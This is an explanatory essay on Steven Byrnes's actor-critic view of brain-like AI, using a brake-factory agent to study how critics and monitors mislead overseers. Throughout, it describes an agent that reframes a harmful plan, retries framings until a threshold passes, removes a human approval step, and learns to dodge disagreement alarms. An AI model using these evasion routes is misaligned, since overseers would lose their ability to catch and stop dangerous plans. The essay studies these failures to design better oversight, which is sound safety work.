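Suppose the agent has thought "deliver on the promised date" a hundred times before. On 95 of those occasions it had tested the goods, and the correct harm value was 0.1, because customers benefited slightly from reliable products. On the other five it hadn't, and the correct value was −2. The average is

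$$0.95\times0.1 + 0.05\times(-2) = -0.005,$$

so a critic that has learned perfectly from this history will give a reading of almost exactly 0. This is the best possible forecast for someone who knows only that the agent is thinking about delivering on time. More feedback of the same kind would leave it unchanged.

The agent may know that it is going to skip the test. That fact is in its world model and would probably come up if the agent thought about the production schedule, but the critic can't use it because it isn't part of the current thought. Even an overseer with full interpretability tools who could read the thought word for word might see nothing wrong with it.

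Designers can't solve this by requiring complete thoughts. Byrnes argues that the world is far too complicated to fit in any brain or computer chip, so every thought includes some things and leaves out others. This is usually harmless because most of what the agent leaves out doesn't matter, but it becomes a problem when the agent has a reason to leave out something important.

This case also shows why accurate critics aren't enough for inner alignment. Byrnes defines inner alignment by comparing a plan's valence with the reward it would bring, but the critics score one thought about the plan at a time. Each reading can be correct for all the occasions on which the agent has had that thought and still be badly wrong about its current plan. More accurate critics would therefore reduce the errors that selection exploits, but they wouldn't necessarily expose a missing test.

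### Old critics and new concepts

Designers might train the critics carefully, check them, and then freeze them before sending the agent out to work. Byrnes has considered a plan of this kind, in which the agent would watch videos that people had labelled, for example to mark where someone was being helpful, and its critics would learn from the labels. He isn't sure it would succeed, partly because the agent's world model would keep learning after the critics were frozen.

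A frozen critic responds to the concepts that existed during its training. Suppose the harm critic learned to react to the concept "untested". After a year in the factory, the agent no longer divides brakes into tested and untested, but estimates a failure rate for each batch from the supplier, the materials and the weather on the day of casting. "This batch has a failure rate of 2 per cent" may describe the same danger, but it has little in common with the thoughts the critic learned from.

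In a simple model, a thought is a list of numbers, and the critic multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the list that represents a danger keeps its overall length but turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the direction that the critic responds to most strongly, a reading of −2 becomes

$$-2\cos\theta.$$

At 60 degrees the reading has shrunk to −1, and at 90 degrees it is 0. The agent still understands the danger, perhaps better than before, but the critic no longer responds to it.

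Sometimes a large part of the world model changes at once, which researchers call an ontological crisis. Byrnes gives the human example of a believer whose main goal is to get into heaven and who then stops believing in heaven. His AI example is an agent that wants to do whatever its owner wants. At first it models the owner as having one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people's wishes conflict and change with the situation, and it is no longer clear what the old goal refers to.

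Such changes are hard to anticipate. Byrnes imagines an agent that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, so its owners have gradually given it more freedom. Then it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and no longer values humans above rocks. The owners would have had no warning from seven years of accurate critic readings, because the critics had been responding to concepts that the agent has since changed.

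A critic that keeps learning can adapt to new concepts, but only after it receives ground truth about them. Until then, its readings have the same problem. Continued training also brings back the risk that the critic will match a faulty reward too closely.

### Questions nobody asked

Suppose the brake factory requires a manager to approve every shipment. Waiting for approval causes delays, so the agent plans to remove that step and tells everyone about it. The plan helps with the task, it is honest, and nobody will get hurt in the near future. All three critic readings are positive and accurate, and the thought leaves out nothing relevant to them. But the overseer may also care whether people can still stop a shipment, and the agent has no critic for that. The overseer therefore can't use the readings to distinguish this plan from one that is safe in every way.

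A critic's name can also mislead an overseer about what the critic predicts. Its designers may call it an honesty critic, but it learns to predict whatever signal they train it on. If they penalize the agent only when people catch it lying, the overseer will see a high "honesty" score for a lie that nobody will discover. The critic has predicted its training signal correctly, so this is a failure of outer alignment, and solving inner alignment wouldn't fix it.

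Byrnes's 30,000 critics would leave fewer questions out, but someone would have to read the answers. If each critic gave a false alarm for one thought in a thousand, they would average 30 false alarms per thought. Byrnes suggests that an AI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, which would mean 300 false alarms a second, and he expects brain-like AI to run at least ten times faster than people. The overseer would need software to filter the alarms, which could filter out an important one.

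Even a dictionary of the agent's concepts wouldn't cover everything, because an agent that keeps learning will invent concepts that have no name. Byrnes says that judging such thoughts directly is like trying to work out how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a printout of the connections in his brain during the game.

Byrnes has suggested one critic with a much broader scope, which would estimate whether an ethical person might plausibly do what the agent is planning. This is closer to listing what is allowed than what is forbidden, so it might catch strange plans nobody foresaw. He calls it a feeble attempt and doesn't expect it to work alone. It might not flag a plan to remove the manager's approval, since ethical people simplify slow procedures all the time. Whether this change is dangerous depends on what the agent will do once nobody has to approve its shipments.

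## What could keep the readings accurate

An agent capable enough to run a brake factory might notice that its critics overrate some of its plans and learn to correct for this. Its designers would then have much less to do.

### Can a capable agent avoid the bias?

Byrnes argues that an AI that can direct its own thinking is open to motivated reasoning, and that an AI that can't will probably never do original science. He calls this argument "pretty watertight" in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*.

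The claim that self-direction brings bias follows from his account of attention, but we can't infer from it how much bias to expect. It would hold even for an agent that fooled itself once a year. The claim about science dates from 2023, and the success of later language models isn't clear evidence against it. A model that works through a hard problem at length tries some approaches and abandons others, so it already directs its own thinking to some extent.

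A reader of the series questioned whether self-direction has to bring bias. People use the same critics to choose plans and to look for flaws in them, and they can't adjust those critics much at short notice. While looking for flaws, an AI might be able to switch its critics to a setting in which "the widget will fail" no longer counted against a thought.

Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he guesses it wouldn't work. An agent often plans and looks for flaws at the same time, and he suspects this mixture is important to its abilities. It also has to decide how much time to spend on each, so it needs a common scale for comparing them. He thinks learned habits would handle this better than a hand-coded switch.

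### Habits that correct for it

Byrnes's short answer to whether future AI will have these biases is "yes, but maybe it doesn't matter too much", because he expects a smart enough agent to learn habits that correct for them. He half-jokingly recommends sending AIs to rationality classes and giving them *The Scout Mindset*, a book about wanting to see things as they are. A very capable AI would sign itself up for the classes or work out the lessons on its own.

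For people, he recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong, for example by planning what they would do if a cherished belief turned out to be false. He also recommends making the search for mistakes attractive. The earlier brainstorming example suggests that they need both. In that example, an unwelcome ending lowered every reading by one standard deviation, and the chance of five positive readings in a row was one in 10,000. Halving the effect of the ending raises that chance to about one in 360, and removing the effect entirely raises it only to about one in 32. If pride in finding mistakes then raises every reading by half a standard deviation, the chance becomes about one in six.

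An agent is most likely to learn such habits when its mistakes have bad consequences for it, as with the forgotten umbrella. Byrnes points out that people can invent things and found successful companies while being confidently wrong about religion or politics. He concludes that developers could build very powerful AI without solving this problem, so they may not solve it in the process. He considers the problem less serious than giving an AI the wrong goals, but an AI that wanted a good future could still cause a catastrophe by accident through wishful thinking.

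The habits may also do little to help an overseer, because accurate beliefs don't guarantee accurate readings. The brake agent may know exactly how often untested brakes fail and still get a harm reading of 0 by thinking of its plan as "deliver on the promised date". The agent has a reason to make a reading more accurate if this would help it get what it wants, but a silent critic's reading doesn't help it choose anything. If an accurate harm reading would lead the overseer to stop a shipment the agent wants to send, the agent is better off with an inaccurate one.

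### Rewarding good forecasts

The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to Byrnes that designers could reward accuracy directly. Besides learning to predict its immediate input, an AI might have only one innate drive, to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Or designers could work out which habits of reasoning lead to good forecasts, train classifiers to recognise them, and reward the AI for reasoning that scores well. An AI that had to follow these habits would find it harder to argue for something false, even under pressure to do so.

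Byrnes liked the idea as one motivation among several, but he wouldn't want it to be the only one in an AI that acts in the world. He thought the classifiers might be redundant in an actor-critic agent, because a critic trained on forecasting success would learn to recognise good reasoning anyway. As with other learned critics, the agent could find reasoning that this critic overrated.

The scoring rule matters too. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event probability $q$ receives $q$ points if it happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. A rule is "proper" if nobody can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe. One such rule uses the squared error as a penalty. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

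$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. Real forecasting competitions have got this wrong. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and some related platforms was not proper. An AI trained on those scores could learn to misreport its beliefs.

Even a proper scoring rule can only score forecasts on questions that somebody eventually answers. If the factory never ships a batch of untested brakes, nobody will find out how many would have failed on the road. An agent that acts on the world can also improve its score by making its forecasts come true. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with live critics in this way, so it is unclear whether skill at forecasting would carry over to judging its own plans.

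### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high score

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent which cares about outcomes will try not to fool itself. He imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him want to follow whichever plan she would rate highest for hard work and good behaviour, or make him want to work hard and behave well.

At first, both versions of the boy act alike. Then the boy who wants high ratings learns that his mother slightly overrates plans involving his gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. He starts spending more time near the gym and less on his work. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted would get an absurdly high rating from his model of her. The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such a trick, and he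 would see that drawing the symbols involved no hard work.

Turner expects the same of any agent that can plan its own thinking. Suppose an agent wants diamonds. It can predict that some lines of thought would trick it into accepting a bad plan and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. Its critics don't have to judge every possible plan correctly, because it isn't searching for the plans that would mislead them most. Turner accepts that some overestimation remains. A researcher might pass over the best of three projects because he was grumpy when he considered it, but this mistake is small and survivable.

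Turner also accepts that such an agent can make worse mistakes. The hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. One desire can also lead an agent to thoughts that wrongly trigger another. Someone who wants a gold laptop might dwell on how buying it would stimulate the economy and help people, so that they also want to buy it out of a wish to do good. Turner calls this motivated reasoning, and it closely resembles how the brake agent gets a good honesty reading by thinking about its promise. He expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough to reach a settlement among its desires, but he gives no experiment to support this.

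Byrnes replied that Turner's real objection was to simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of plans. He also thought that Turner had hidden the conflict by leaving out the programmer. If the programmer and the agent mean slightly different things by "diamond", the programmer sees the agent exploiting a loophole, while the agent thinks it has found a clever way to make diamonds. After they talked, Turner clarified that he was objecting to agents whose main or only goal is a high grade, not to agents that use a grader to compare a few plans.

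Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how the mother would give her son exactly the right values. She might end up with a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, takes increasingly hard courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who once mistook a picture of a diamond for a real one might produce an AI that wants pictures of diamonds. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, and that an agent with a slightly weakened desire for diamonds would still make them. Shah agreed, but he was worried about an agent that wanted the wrong thing.

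Shah also gave an example in which caring about outcomes doesn't prevent the search for a convenient interpretation. An AI with a huge number of diamond factories finds a way to save a little energy by letting in some impurities. Because the total saving across the factories is large, the AI has good reason to spend time asking how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It is testing the limits of its own concept in the direction that would save energy, though it isn't trying to deceive itself.

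Turner's argument gives designers a good reason not to make high critic readings the agent's goal. But the readings of Byrnes's agent are misleadingly high whatever its goal, because it keeps the thought that scores highest.

Foresight can also protect bad priorities. In one of Turner's stories, the hard-working boy predicts that his friends' talk about the video game *Fortnite* will distract him in maths, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He is aware only of wanting to leave. Similarly, an agent that wants to deliver brakes on time could predict that thinking about the missing test will lead to a delay, and turn its attention elsewhere.

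### Adding more critics

Designers who don't want to rely on the agent's own efforts could train several critics to forecast the same signal and average their readings. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of each critic's error variance comes from errors that all the critics share. With $k$ critics and $n$ framings of one plan, the winning framing's average reading is too high by

$$m_n s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

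With one critic and a hundred framings, the excess is $2.51s$. Nine critics with independent errors reduce it to $0.84s$, but nine that share half of their error variance reduce it only to $1.87s$. With that much shared error, even an unlimited number of critics would leave $1.77s$.

A stricter method is to use the lowest of the nine readings. If the critics' errors are independent, the winner's reading is then about $0.17s$ too low on average. If half the error variance is shared, it is still about $1.0s$ too high. The method also makes the agent more cautious about everything, because the lowest of nine independent readings for a randomly chosen thought is on average $1.49s$ too low. Lowering every thought's reading equally wouldn't change the agent's preferences, but the critics' readings vary more for unfamiliar ideas, so the method lowers those more and the agent would tend to reject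 the good ones along with the bad.

The best recent evidence for using several critics comes from Chang and colleagues' agent, which has ten value functions. But their test measured how well simulated bodies moved, so it doesn't show whether several critics would give an overseer an accurate view of an agent's plans.

Nine critics also need more computation than one. Byrnes suspects that the brain's valence critic uses far more neurons than its salivation critic and is therefore more accurate, so copying the critics that matter most may take a lot of computation. Designers would also need to train the copies on different examples, or their errors would be too similar. All nine would still receive the same incomplete thought. If it leaves out the missing brake test, they may all agree on a harm reading of 0.

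### Stopping when something looks wrong

Designers could treat disagreement between the critics as a warning instead of averaging them. Byrnes suggests other warning signs. A critic could forecast a range of values instead of a single number, and a wide range would indicate uncertainty. The difference between expected and actual reward might swing between positive and negative as the agent considered different sides of a plan, much as a person feels torn. The world model might settle on an interpretation to which it assigns a very low probability, which would suggest that the agent was confused.

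A simple monitor could watch for these signs and force the valence negative, so that the agent drops the thought. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting such cases but doesn't know what the agent should do next. If every unusual plan sets off the monitor, the agent may do nothing. If the monitor gave a false alarm for one thought in a hundred, the agent would get through 200 thoughts uninterrupted only about 13 per cent of the time.

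A paralysed agent is usually safe, except where inaction is dangerous, as when flying a plane. But its owners want it to do useful work, so Byrnes expects them to make the monitor less sensitive until the agent does. By then, the monitor may no longer stop the plans that worried them.

The monitor could instead pause the agent and ask people to judge the thought. This works only if they can understand the thought, and Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough for that. An agent that wanted to ask for help could explain itself much better. But oversight would then depend on the motivations that the monitor was meant to check, and the agent might ask a leading question or ask a supervisor who was drunk.

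Forcing valence negative also trains the thought generator to avoid thoughts that the critics disagree about. Every critic will misjudge some of the thoughts it produces instead in the same way, and an alarm based on disagreement can't detect those errors. No one has published a test of Byrnes's scheme in an agent with live critics, so nobody knows how quickly an agent would learn to get around it.

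### Minimum scores

Adding up the critics' readings lets a very good score on one make up for a terrible score on another. Byrnes thinks this is probably a bad design, especially for safety-related critics. He would give less and less credit for further improvement on each critic, or require a minimum score on each before considering the total.

In the brake factory, a rule against plans with a harm reading below −1 would block "ship untested", which reads −2, however much the agent wanted to finish the job. But it would allow "deliver on the promised date", which reads 0 and leads to the same actions.

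A minimum score is also less strict if the agent can keep rephrasing a plan. In the earlier example of a plan whose correct harm value was −2, a threshold of −1 rejected 84 per cent of the framings. But if the agent can try ten framings with independent errors, at least one will pass 82 per cent of the time.

Raising the minimum to 0 cuts that figure to 21 per cent. But it also rejects half of all framings of a plan whose correct harm value is 0, and an agent that could try a hundred framings of the harmful plan would still get past it 90 per cent of the time. To set the minimum, designers need to know both how much harm they would accept and how many attempts the agent will make.

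### Keeping critics silent

A critic whose reading doesn't affect the agent's choice avoids some of this pressure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR AI, makes a similar point about AI systems that help people train or check another AI. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than an interpretability tool that has little to do with its goal. Exploitation is also more likely if the main system has information about its situation, or has the ability and computing power to search for a weakness in the helper.

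The drawback of a silent critic is that it doesn't stop anything by itself. Once an overseer rejects plans because of the critic's readings, those readings affect which plans go ahead. If the agent can reword the same plan and resubmit it until the overseer accepts it, the calculation for ten attempts applies too. Training the agent on the rejections would push it even further toward plans that get acceptable readings.

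One compromise is to use some critics for everyday decisions and keep others for occasional audits, without training on the results. The audit critics would remain useful for longer, but the overseer would have to ignore most of their warnings or accept that each response to a warning would give the agent some information about them.

### Labelling what the agent chooses

New labels can correct a critic instead of just making it harder to exploit. They work best on the thoughts that the agent selects. Suppose a plan has a hundred framings, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of $s$, and each label fully corrects the critic's score for one framing. If people always label the highest-scoring framing, they need about 40 labels before no framing is overrated by more than $0.25s$. If they label 40 framings at random instead, the most overrated of the other 60 will still be overrated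 by about $2.3s$ on average.

Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments support this approach, since labels on the planner's own attempts helped most. Some researchers therefore treat a critic's vulnerability as a question of how many labels it needs. They reason that if the agent exploits one of the critic's mistakes, the result appears among the examples that people see, and they can correct the mistake.

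The argument depends on people recognising the mistake before it does serious damage. They can label a robot's failed attempt to open a drawer at little risk, but they can't check an agent's harm critic by letting the agent take over a power station.

Labelled videos are safer, but Byrnes thinks they could still give an AI the wrong goal. Suppose it watches Alice deceive Bob and learns that deception is bad. Its designers want it to avoid deceiving people itself, but it might instead learn to stop anyone from deceiving anyone else, and a powerful AI could pursue that goal in alarming ways. Labelling the AI's own actions would be closer to what the designers want, but it would bring back the risk that the AI learns only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says he isn't sure how to solve this.

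### An agent rewarded for finding flaws

Designers could build a second agent that gets a reward for finding flaws in the first agent's plans. It would have the same motivation as a human red team and would keep searching where the first agent would have given up.

A second agent that looks for flaws could learn to see ones that aren't there, because picking the most convincing of many weak objections inflates its critic's reading, just as picking a framing does. There is no reason to expect the two agents' errors to cancel, since the agents may search for different lengths of time and have critics of different quality.

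The designers could reward reports of flaws only when somebody confirms them. A worker could test ten brakes from the batch to find out whether a reported flaw is real, which would cost less than an accident. But if nobody can test a plan safely, a person would have to judge the two agents' arguments. Turner doubts that judging is easier than planning when the planner knows how the judge thinks and can exploit that knowledge.

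The flaw-finder also needs information that the factory agent might leave out, such as the production records, and perhaps permission to inspect the brakes. If it receives only "deliver on the promised date", it may be no better able than the harm critic to detect that a test is missing.

### Describing the plan again

An overseer could instead have separate software describe the planned actions without using the agent's words, and run the critics on each new description. The agent would still choose the plan, but not the framing the overseer judges it by. Double Q-learning separates choosing an action from scoring it for a similar reason.

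Suppose the software describes the plan to skip the brake test as "ship untested". That description has a total score of 0, compared with 8 for "deliver on the promised date". To treat both plans alike, the software also redescribes the plan to run the test as "miss the promised date". This description gets −1 for the task, −2 for honesty and 1 for harm, a total of −2, compared with 5 for the agent's own description, "test and deliver late".

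If the overseer averages the two totals for each plan, skipping the test gets 4 and running it gets 1.5. If the overseer uses the lower total, they get 0 and −2. Skipping the test, the dangerous plan, scores higher both times because an unflattering description also lowers the safe plan's score.

The plans differ more clearly in their harm readings. The lowest is −2 for skipping the test and 1 for running it. If the overseer rejects any plan with a harm reading below −1 under either description, the agent has to run the test. In this example, the overseer needs both the minimum score and the new description. The minimum score failed before because the agent's framing hid the danger, and the new description fails if the overseer looks only at totals.

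Using more descriptions makes it more likely that one will mention the danger, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a plan's correct harm value is 0, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer uses ten descriptions with independent errors. At least one reading will fall below −1 about 82 per cent of the time, so if one such reading is enough to reject a plan, the overseer will reject most harmless plans. Averaging the ten readings avoids this, but it can hide a real problem. If only one description mentions the missing test and gets a reading of −2, while the others get 0, the average is −0.2.

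There seems to be no published test of this method on an agent with live critics. The closest support comes from Howe and Carroll's judge, which correctly rejected some answers when it couldn't see the model's arguments for them. Hiding the arguments helped, but the judge already had the request and the rules it needed to evaluate the answers.

For a brake shipment, the software could use the agent's instructions to the factory, which would show whether it had ordered a test. A five-year plan to win over a government has no such list. The software would have to translate the agent's thoughts into terms that people and critics could interpret, and the agent might be using concepts that people don't have.

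The researcher John Wentworth is hopeful about such translation because he expects useful concepts to reflect patterns that any capable mind could find. For example, someone from a desert may have no concept of snow but can learn it by seeing some. Byrnes is less confident that this will work for concepts such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, especially in a future that the AI has greatly changed. If the software can't translate part of a plan, it has to guess that part or omit it, and the new description may be as incomplete as the agent's own.
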